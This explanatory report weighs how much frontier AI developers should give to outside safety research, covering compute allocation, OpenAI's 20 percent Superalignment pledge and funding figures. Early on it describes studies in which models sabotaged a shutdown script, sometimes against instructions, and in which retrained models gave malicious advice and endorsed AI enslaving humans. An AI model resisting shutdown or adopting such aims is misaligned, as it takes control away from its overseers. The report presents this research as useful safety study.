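# How much AI developers should contribute to outside safety research

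## The question, and what outside safety research needs

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Researchers test how a model behaves when it has a reason to misbehave, try to work out why, and look for training methods that change the behaviour. The companies that train the models do a good deal of this themselves. *Outside safety research* is done by people who are neither employed nor directed by the developer of the system they study, mostly in universities, non-profits and government institutes.

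Outside researchers still depend on developers, which own the models the researchers want to study and hold the records of how the public uses them. Some people therefore propose requiring frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, to support outside safety research. In this report, a *contribution* is any money, computing power, model access or data that a developer gives to this research, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it.

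Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, and spending on it includes data centres and power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains that Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its customers already want more than it can serve. It can buy more at short notice, but usually at a higher price, so on any given day its supply of chips is more or less fixed and all of it is in demand. Anthropic also had no spare profit, having made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months. What share of its chips and its income, if any, should go to safety researchers it does not control?

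This question is separate from how much a developer should spend on its own safety teams, though people often confuse the two. A company could use half its chips for its own safety work and give outsiders nothing. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute was for its own research on controlling very capable AI.

### What outside researchers use

Some outside studies need little more than salaries and a paid account. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of easy maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. Several models sabotaged the script so that they could finish, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The experiment included more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which required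 a lot of *inference* (running a finished model to answer requests), but anyone can buy inference. Palisade could not buy the full text of the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer, because OpenAI doesn't show it to customers. That text would have been useful evidence on whether a model was trying to stay switched on or had put the task ahead of the instruction.

Other studies have to change a model, which takes more resources. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues used a retraining service that OpenAI sells to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious advice and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The team also repeated the experiment on open-weight models, whose developers publish the *weights*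 (the numbers that make up the trained model). Researchers need chips to retrain these models.

The published weights also made a follow-up study possible. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues examined retrained versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour, and much of that behaviour disappeared when they removed the pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same to GPT-4o, because the retraining service lets customers alter the model and read its answers but doesn't give them the weights. The Qwen model was also far smaller than a frontier model, so outsiders can only guess whether the finding applies to frontier models.

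Other questions are about what happens to real users. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly studied loneliness and emotional dependence among people who talk to ChatGPT. Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had 981 volunteers use the chatbot for four weeks, and found that heavier daily use went with more loneliness and dependence. A university can run an experiment like that if it can pay for the volunteers and staff. For a companion study, the project ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations, which required OpenAI's help because OpenAI has the conversations.

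Money can buy staff, inference and rented chips on the open market, but it ordinarily can't buy a closed model's weights or its users' records, so a researcher who needs those has to ask the developer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for others. A developer that shares its weights or data therefore gives up some secrecy, and perhaps some of its users' privacy, but no computing capacity, whereas a chip running a university's experiment can't do other work at the same time.

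### How a developer divides its compute

Sastry and colleagues split the life of an AI system into development, in which the developer designs, trains and improves a model, and deployment, in which people use it. Development includes capability research, which is meant to make models more able, and safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to do harm. A developer can therefore use its chips for capability research, safety research or customers, which is how the economist Gan (2026) sets out the problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Unless the developer buys more chips, an extra hour of chip time for safety has to come from customers or capability research. If it does buy more, it faces the same choice about how to use the new ones.

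For his calculations Gan assumes a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into customers. Those are round numbers for a model. The real ones are hard to come by, partly because developers do not run three separate sets of machines. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and moves it around as needs change. The line between the two kinds of research is also blurred, since a technique that somebody invents to make a model follow instructions safely may make it better at following instructions in general. (The usual name for this is *capability spillover*.)

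What the public does have is a handful of figures on the split between research and customers, and a single one on safety.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and spending, estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to figures Gan collects. The estimate for Anthropic in 2025 is about 60 percent. All three figures count some safety work as research, so they don't show how much went to capabilities alone. The two OpenAI figures come from separate Epoch publications, and some of the drop between them may be due to a change of method. The figures are also shares of dollars, which may differ from shares of chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts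 in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones. If a company uses expensive rented chips to meet a surge in customer demand and cheaper ones for research, the dollar figures will understate the share of its chips used for research.

Anthropic's spending is now better documented, because companies must publish their accounts before selling shares in the United States, and Anthropic did so on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing, so nothing comparable exists for it. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most $2.38 billion, or 27 percent, went on serving paying customers, by Tom's Hardware's reading of the accounts. Gan puts the ceiling for the whole of 2025 at 38 percent. These are ceilings presumably because the accounting line they rest on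 can include costs other than compute. At least 62 percent of the money in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, therefore went on something other than serving paying customers. Epoch's figure of 60 percent for 2025 is close to that, which is mildly reassuring about Epoch's method, though the two figures do not count quite the same things.

The 73 percent includes more than research. It also covers free use of Claude and Anthropic employees' use of it for all sorts of work. Tom's Hardware estimates the free use at no more than $640 million for the half-year. Subtracting that leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use together. That amount includes safety research, but nobody outside the company can separate the three categories.

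In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute had gone to safety in one particular week of that year, based on what Gan describes as best-effort labels. The share of all its compute must be smaller. If the whole 73 percent had been research, safety would have taken a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, or about $390 million over the half-year. This figure is rough because it applies one week's share to six months and assumes that spending is proportional to compute. It also leaves out researchers' salaries. Still, it gives an idea of the scale of one leading developer's safety computing, which is small next to what the company spends on serving customers.

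None of these figures measures what a developer gives to outsiders. If Anthropic gives a university free use of Claude, the cost presumably falls under free access or research, where readers of the accounts can't identify it. The most visible gift in the reports on the filing is a $2 billion charge in the third quarter, which The Tribune attributes to a programme for matching donations. Because that programme is charitable, it would be wrong to treat the charge as a budget for safety research. A contribution rule would therefore start from a number that no developer publishes in its accounts.

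### The parts of a contribution rule

A rule that developers should give a percentage needs both a *rate*, such as 5 percent, and a *base*, the amount to which the rate applies. The choice of base can matter as much as the rate. In the first half of 2026, one percent of Anthropic's revenue would have been $163 million, one percent of its compute spending about $90 million, and one percent of its spending on training, research and internal use about $59 million or somewhat more. One percent of its operating profit would have been nothing, because it made a loss.

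A rule could name a fixed sum instead, but the industry is growing so fast that the sum would soon be a much smaller share of compute spending. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. A fixed quarterly payment equal to one percent of its average quarterly compute spending in the first half of the year would have been less than half a percent of its third-quarter spending.

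The *threshold* is the size above which a developer has to contribute, and it determines whether the rule covers a start-up or a university that trains its own models. The rule also needs to specify the *form* of the contribution. The studies above suggest that this matters, since cash would have been of little help to someone who wanted to look inside GPT-4o. The *recipient* could be researchers the developer chooses itself, or a *pooled fund* that several developers pay into and a separate body hands out.

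The last element is *enforcement*, meaning the legal force of the rule and the means of checking that developers comply. A contribution can rest on a promise, a contract or a statute. One that is compulsory for a whole industry and reserved for a stated purpose is a *levy*. Some bases are easier to check than others. Auditors already review revenue. Sastry and colleagues point out that total compute is fairly easy to measure and verify because it comes from large physical machines. Research compute is harder to check. Anthropic plans its capacity "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a rule that took a share of research compute would require the company to keep accounts that, on Gan's reading of the filing, it does not yet keep.

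## What developers have promised and what outside researchers have received

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research. People still disagree about what total the fifth was to be taken from, who was supposed to receive it and whether they did. The promise concerned OpenAI's own staff, so it offered little to outside researchers. But it had a rate, a base and a recipient, which makes it a useful test case for a contribution rule, and it went badly. Developers have also given outsiders money and access, in smaller amounts and with less publicity.

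### The 20 percent pledge

The promise comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023 that announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), led the team and gave themselves four years. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment work as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team therefore needed chips both for ordinary experiments and to run the software that would do much of its research.

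OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Leike that "20% of compute is not a small amount". OpenAI also planned to share the results widely and considered helping to make other companies' models safe part of the work, but outsiders who wanted to use the compute had to apply for a job.

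OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" and described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", so readers could easily think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute.

Those two words matter a great deal when a company's compute is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of computing capacity in July 2023, set aside 0.2 units for safety and ran them continuously for four years. Safety research would get 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 unit-years of compute, where a unit-year is the whole July 2023 capacity running for a year.

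The company's total over the same four years depends on how fast it adds chips. If capacity doubles smoothly every year, it averages 1 ÷ ln 2 = 1.44 units in the first year, and each later year's total is twice the one before. The four years add up to 21.6 unit-years, and the safety block's 0.8 unit-years is 3.7 percent of that. If capacity doubles every six months, the first-year average is 3 ÷ (2 × ln 2) = 2.16 units, and each later year's total is four times the one before. The four years then add up to 183.9 unit-years, and the safety block is 0.4 percent of that.

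| Year of the pledge | Total compute, doubling yearly | Safety block's share | Total compute, doubling every six months | Safety block's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.44 | 13.9% | 2.16 | 9.2% |
| Second | 2.89 | 6.9% | 8.66 | 2.3% |
| Third | 5.77 | 3.5% | 34.6 | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 11.5 | 1.7% | 138.5 | 0.1% |
| All four | 21.6 | 3.7% | 183.9 | 0.4% |

Both growth rates are illustrative. Gan assumes the faster one for a future period of very rapid progress, and nobody has measured it at OpenAI. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, which is roughly a tripling each year. At that pace, the fixed block would be about 1.1 percent of four years' compute. The real share would probably be lower, because gigawatts measure electricity and newer chips do more computation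 with the same amount.

If a developer reserves a constant share of its compute for safety, such as the 5 percent in Gan's model, the amount reserved grows with its total compute. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled every six months, its fixed block would have fallen from 20 percent of the total to 5 percent after a year.

The pledge can be read more generously if "secured" includes chips not yet delivered. By July 2023 OpenAI may have signed contracts for chips that would only arrive in later years. If those count, OpenAI promised more than 20 percent of the compute it was running at the time. If it had already contracted for all the compute it would use until 2027, the pledge amounted to a full 20 percent of that compute. OpenAI gave no figure in its post for how much it had secured, so readers couldn't work out the size of the promise even on the day it was published.

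### What the team received

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team had never received the promised compute. Kahn, an editor at Fortune, had spoken to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20 percent. The team could ask for more between budget meetings, but management routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

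All of these sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the July 2023 stock. Because that amount was fixed, the company's growth can't explain the shortfall.

One of them told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the amount. It might have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. If the 5 percent applies to the July 2023 stock, the total comes to a quarter of the amount in the table, or 0.9 percent of all compute if the company's capacity doubles yearly and 0.1 percent if it doubles every six months.

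It would have been easiest for OpenAI to deliver most of the promised compute at the end. If its compute doubled every year, the company could have handed over all 0.8 unit-years in the fourth year and given up only 7 percent of that year's compute. But this would have hurt the team, which had committed to solving the problem within the same four years. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger from every later system, which is a more general reason to object to late delivery.

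The anonymous sources told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The fear was reasonable, because OpenAI at that time made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised it. (Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.) Two people also made similar complaints under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Saunders (2024), another former employee, told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". These accounts are fairly good evidence that the team was short of chips, though weaker than an audit would be.

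The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about the team's compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a public four-year commitment depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company.

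The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, though a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Goldman (2024), also at Fortune, cited a Bloomberg report of 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. About 25 people remained on the team, according to Kahn, and the company reassigned them. The team had lasted a little over ten months. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person, had left.

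### OpenAI's answer

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. In a letter that Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked the company to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it was not doing so, to say what percentage it was dedicating.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the lawmakers on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwon said the company would continue to uphold its promise, which he described as 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company, not one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced, committing OpenAI to "at least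 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon did not say what percentage OpenAI had spent so far.

OpenAI has a partial defense, because it pledged the compute to solving the alignment problem and, strictly speaking, never said that all of it would go to the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. In 2023 it called that team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

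The same announcement makes the rest of the case hard to accept. OpenAI had promised the compute specifically for aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and described this as additional to its existing work to make current products like ChatGPT safer. A year later, Kwon and Altman were talking about safety in general. On their definition, OpenAI could apparently reach 20 percent by counting work on ChatGPT that it would have done anyway, without moving any chips to the original problem.

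OpenAI's idea of safety research also seemed to be shifting. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. Such testing is valuable, but a company has commercial reasons to do it before it sells a product.

Altman also didn't give a date for the compute total used to calculate the promised share. Someone who read only his post would think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its current compute, which by then was much more than it had promised in the 2023 announcement.

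OpenAI failed the team that it had named as its main bet, but outsiders can't determine whether it has broken the pledge as Kwon described it. They would need to know how much compute the company had in July 2023, how much it has since used for safety and which projects it counts. The four years run until July 2027, and the announcement included no schedule, so OpenAI could still argue that most of the compute is yet to come.

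Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman might have brought some of that out. Musk accused them of abandoning the company's charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. Campbell said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her reported testimony was about the closing of safety teams, not the 20 percent.

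Accounts differ on when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both her own team and Superalignment were to close. Goldman and Kahn had already reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, and their date is safer to use. It is consistent with the Courthouse News report that Campbell left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams.

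Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was unlikely to settle whether the company had kept its compute pledge, and the verdict did not settle it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on, according to ABC News, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* explains that the verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims.

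### Money and access for outsiders

Also in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers agreed to a set of promises with the US government. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* include a promise to advance "ongoing research in AI safety", especially research on how AI systems reach decisions and on making them harder to misuse. A later item repeats the promise in general terms. Neither item specifies a sum or share, and a company could satisfy both entirely with its own employees.

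Elsewhere in the document, the companies agreed to draw on independent experts when testing major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses. The bounties come closest to a contribution to outside research, because they pay outsiders for safety work. But they pay for finding a fault in a particular system, and somebody who wants to spend two years studying why such faults arise needs a different kind of support.

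The first sizeable commitment came in October 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, paid for by the four companies and several philanthropists. In December, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. University laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a $150,000 fellowship, half of it for compute and other research costs. If the source who said the Superalignment team was short of chips from the beginning is right, OpenAI was offering money to outsiders while refusing chips to that team.

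Developers have since put money into a British government scheme. The UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, public bodies and charities. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026.

Companies also help researchers use their models. OpenAI gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic runs a similar programme. That amount pays for a modest set of queries, though valuing such credits as a contribution is a separate problem.

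Access to unreleased models is rarer and probably more valuable. When Altman defended the 20 percent pledge in August 2024, he also said that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, early access to its next major model. In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for developers to slow down, and Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to make the same commitment. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. These embedded evaluators might see things that no university has been able to study. But neither company also promised a share of its compute or a research budget, and an evaluator who notices something strange in a model may need a lot of computing time to find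 the cause.

The largest recent research gift by a developer was the initial $200 million that Anthropic announced in June 2026 for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the money will pay for trials and evaluations of promising public policies, though the company gave few details. At the same time, Anthropic announced a $150 million fellowship programme for people early in their careers, to help spread the benefits of AI across the United States. Both may be good causes, but they should not count towards the safety total because neither funds research on making AI systems safe. They do show that a developer can commit nine-figure sums to outside work while running at an operating loss.

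The table compares these sums with the donors' revenue. For OpenAI, it uses the annualised revenue Friar gave for the end of each year, which was $2 billion for 2023 and more than $20 billion for 2025. A growing company's revenue over the year is lower than its year-end annualised figure, so the 2023 percentage probably understates the share of actual revenue. The February 2026 row uses the end-of-2025 figure.

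| Date | Giver and purpose | Sum | Giver's revenue | Sum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four developers and philanthropists, AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Alphabet (Google's parent) $307 billion, Microsoft $212 billion; the other two far smaller | About 0.002% |
| December 2023 | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, alignment grants | $10 million | OpenAI: $2 billion, annualised | About 0.5%, counting Schmidt's money |
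| February 2026 | OpenAI, Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Over $20 billion, annualised | Under 0.04% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, research on jobs and the economy | $200 million | About $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | About 0.6% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, fellowships | $150 million | As above | About 0.45% |

The first percentage is a little unfair because most of what Google and Microsoft earn has nothing to do with frontier AI. The two OpenAI rows are more informative. The company's annualised revenue grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, yet its 2026 gift was smaller than the fund it had financed jointly with Schmidt. The three safety sums total about $27.5 million. Anthropic spent about fourteen times as much, or $390 million, on internal safety computing in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate made earlier from its accounts.

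These are announced sums. Actual spending in any one year may have been lower, since a fund can take years to pay out its grants, or higher, since a company can give privately. But only a lot of unannounced giving would change the general picture.

### What the record shows about voluntary pledges

AI Lab Watch, a project that keeps a public list of developers' commitments, argues that a company that identifies a good action should announce it and then show that it is following through. OpenAI announced its 20 percent commitment but did not show that it was carrying it out. The announcement still had some value because it gave journalists a figure to check and senators something to ask about. The White House commitments have drawn less scrutiny of this kind, perhaps because it is hard to say what would break a promise to advance safety research. This difference could well discourage other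 companies from publishing specific figures.

One answer is to make the numbers more precise. Without any new law, OpenAI could have stated its July 2023 stock of computing power in chip-hours, set an amount for each year, defined which projects counted and reported annually on what it had delivered. Publishing these figures would have revealed something about its capacity to competitors, but an independent auditor could have reviewed them in confidence.

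Wording promises more carefully does less to address competition between developers. A developer that gives away compute pays for it alone, while its rivals can read the resulting safety papers for free. When an action is costly for one developer alone but worthwhile if all of them take it, AI Lab Watch suggests conditional commitments, in which each company promises to act once it is assured that the others will too. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators shows that one developer's promise can lead another to make the same one. Neither has yet made a comparable offer of compute for outside researchers, which would cost them more.

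One disputed pledge does not show that developers never keep their promises. Their cash gifts have been small, but a company can't take back a grant at its next quarterly budget meeting, as it can a share of its own chips. The Superalignment team had to ask for its chips repeatedly at those meetings and did not get them, even though a co-founder led the team and the company had publicly promised them. A university group would have less influence, and would probably need a contract or a statute to hold a developer to a share of its compute.

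## Arguments that developers owe a contribution, and the objections

Before requiring developers to contribute a share of their compute, a government would have to explain why they owe it. There are four main arguments: developers create the danger, they underfund knowledge that everyone needs, they gain the most and can afford to pay, and they hold models and chips that the research depends on. Only the last is a reason to support outside researchers in particular, because a developer could meet the obligation behind the other three by hiring more safety staff of its own.

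### Developers create the risk

Under the polluter-pays principle, a factory that dirties a river should pay to keep the river clean, even if the people downstream could afford to do it themselves. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A company that exposes other people to a serious risk for its own gain should pay to reduce that risk.
2. Frontier developers expose other people to a serious risk by training and releasing more capable models.
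3. Safety research reduces that risk.
4. Therefore, frontier developers should pay for safety research.

The moral premise is hard to reject when the people at risk never agreed to the risk, but applying it is harder when several parties share the blame. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a crime is responsible for the crime, and chipmakers help make frontier models possible. But the developer decides how to train a model and when to release it, so it can usually do the most to reduce the danger.

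*The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of dangers drawn from earlier studies, likens profit-focused developers to the fossil-fuel industry, whose products harm people who never bought them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains how developers can push risk onto others even when a catastrophe would ruin them too. In a model with three equal developers, a catastrophe destroys all three businesses, but each developer weighs only the loss of its own. Each therefore counts about a third of the harm that its extra speed could do to the industry. The model leaves out everyone outside the industry, so the share of the harm that developers ignore is presumably larger in reality.

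Safety research reduces the risk only if developers use the results, and it can increase the risk if it also makes models more capable. Both are reasons to choose projects carefully rather than fund none.

Some people would object that the harm is too uncertain to charge for. Nobody can measure the chance that a future AI system escapes human control the way a regulator can measure a factory's discharge. The figures that Gan collects range from medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers to 75 percent in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developers go at full speed. These figures also estimate different events. A government would have to make up a number to charge each developer for exactly the harm it was likely to cause.

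This objection counts strongly against a precise charge but only weakly against charging developers anything. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He adds that many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. Someone who thinks those experts overestimate the risk tenfold would still have a reason to spend something. If the danger is too poorly understood to set a charge, as a developer might argue, that is also a fairly good reason for the developer to pay for research into it.

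One objection to a levy is that liability law already gives developers a reason to pay for safety research. If courts make a company compensate everyone its product harms, the company gains from funding research as long as another dollar of research prevents more than a dollar of harm, and a levy on top would charge it twice. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that liability doesn't provide enough incentive in the worst cases, because a disaster could be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards.

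Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would save everyone else far more. Private insurance has the same limit, because the insurer would also run out of money. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay fees based on expert estimates of the risk they pose, and the fees help fund safety research.

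The objection that developers would pay twice is fair for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice to one patient, where a court can identify the victim and the developer can afford the damages. A contribution is easier to justify if it pays for research on harms that no company could compensate for.

None of this shows that a developer should fund outside researchers. A factory that fits its own filter has met its duty under the polluter-pays principle, and nobody asks it to fund a university's filter as well.

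### Rivals share the benefit of safety research

Safety knowledge is non-rivalrous, as data and models are, and once it is out it is hard to keep anyone from using it, which makes it a *public good*. This gives a different reason to expect too little safety research:

1. When a developer publishes a finding about how to make AI systems safe, its rivals can use it for free.
2. The developer that paid for the finding therefore gets only part of the benefit.
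3. A company that gets only part of the benefit of research will buy too little of it.
4. Therefore, developers will underfund safety research unless something makes them pay more.

Suppose a finding would cost $40 million to produce and be worth $30 million to each of three developers. No developer would pay for it alone, even though it would be worth $90 million to the industry and a good deal more to everyone else.

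How far this applies depends on the research. A fix for a quirk of one company's model is of little use to its rivals, so the company gets most of the benefit. Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that businesses and governments tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often know less about the product and may not bear the harm it causes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are capable and safe. A developer that sells to banks therefore has a commercial reason to study reliability. The shortage of research is probably worst for rare or distant dangers that no customer is paying to avoid.

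Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), claim that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in capabilities as in safety. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If all the rest went to capability research, the ratio was about 16 to one, a little below their range, though this leaves out salaries. A lopsided ratio doesn't prove underfunding. An aircraft maker spends more on building planes than on crash tests, and may be right to. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's better argument is that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful systems while the public shares the gravest risks.

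Even if developers underfund safety research, it doesn't follow that they should make up the shortfall. Governments usually pay for public goods out of general taxation, and there are good reasons to do so here. Everyone benefits from safer AI, people who have more already pay more tax, and publicly funded researchers don't need to please the companies they study. A special charge on developers might also not work as intended. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists among the problems of AI taxes that the burden can end up on someone other than the company that pays, and that the taxed activity can move elsewhere.

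Developers might well pass the cost on to their customers, but those customers benefit from the activity that creates the risk. A general tax would also charge people who never use AI and had no say in whether anyone built it. If general taxation covers the cost of making an AI service safe, the service's price will be too low and people will buy too much of it. It is therefore fairer for developers to fund research on dangers they create, and for taxpayers to fund more basic work that would be worth doing anyway. Governments can combine the two, as Britain did when it put public and company money into the Alignment Project.

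Public money can't buy a closed model's weights either, so general taxation is a serious alternative to a cash contribution but not to access.

### Developers gain the most and can afford it

People often say that AI companies should pay because they are the ones getting rich. Stated more carefully:

1. When somebody has to bear the cost of making an activity safe, those who gain most from the activity, or who can pay with the least sacrifice, should bear more of it.
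2. Frontier developers gain a great deal from AI and can afford to pay.
3. Therefore, frontier developers should bear more of the cost of AI safety research than most people do.

The companies that gain most from AI may not be the ones most able to pay. The chipmakers and cloud providers that developers buy from may make more profit from AI than the developers do. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026 but still promised $350 million to outside causes in June. A fast-growing company can raise money from investors who expect large profits later, so its current profit is a poor measure of what it can afford.

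This argument is flawed because it would apply to any rich company. If developers should pay for AI safety because they can afford it, then so should profitable oil companies and banks. It is also unclear why developers should pay for AI safety rather than malaria nets. Governments already tax profits and capital gains because the people and companies that earn them can afford to pay. Ability to pay can help decide how to divide a cost, but only among people who have some other reason to bear it.

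If developers owe a contribution because they create the risk, ability to pay can help determine how much each one owes. A company with billions in revenue should then pay more than a start-up, even if both train risky models, and a rule might excuse a university altogether. But a rich developer could still meet this obligation by spending the whole amount in-house.

### Developers hold what the research needs

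The last argument resembles the one for a duty to rescue. If you are the only person near a drowning child and you have a rope, you should throw it, even if you didn't cause the child to fall in.

1. If research could prevent serious harm and only one party has something the research needs, that party should share it when the cost of sharing is small compared with the harm.
2. Some outside safety research needs models, user records or chips that only frontier developers have.
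3. The cost of sharing them is small compared with the harm the research could prevent.
4. Therefore, developers should share them with outside safety researchers.

Unlike the other arguments, this one directly concerns outsiders, and a developer can't answer it by denying that its products cause harm. But its strength depends on what the researchers are asking for. Only the developer can provide access to a closed model, whereas a university with enough money can rent chips elsewhere. The argument therefore supports donating compute mainly when chips are so scarce that researchers can't rent enough at a reasonable price.

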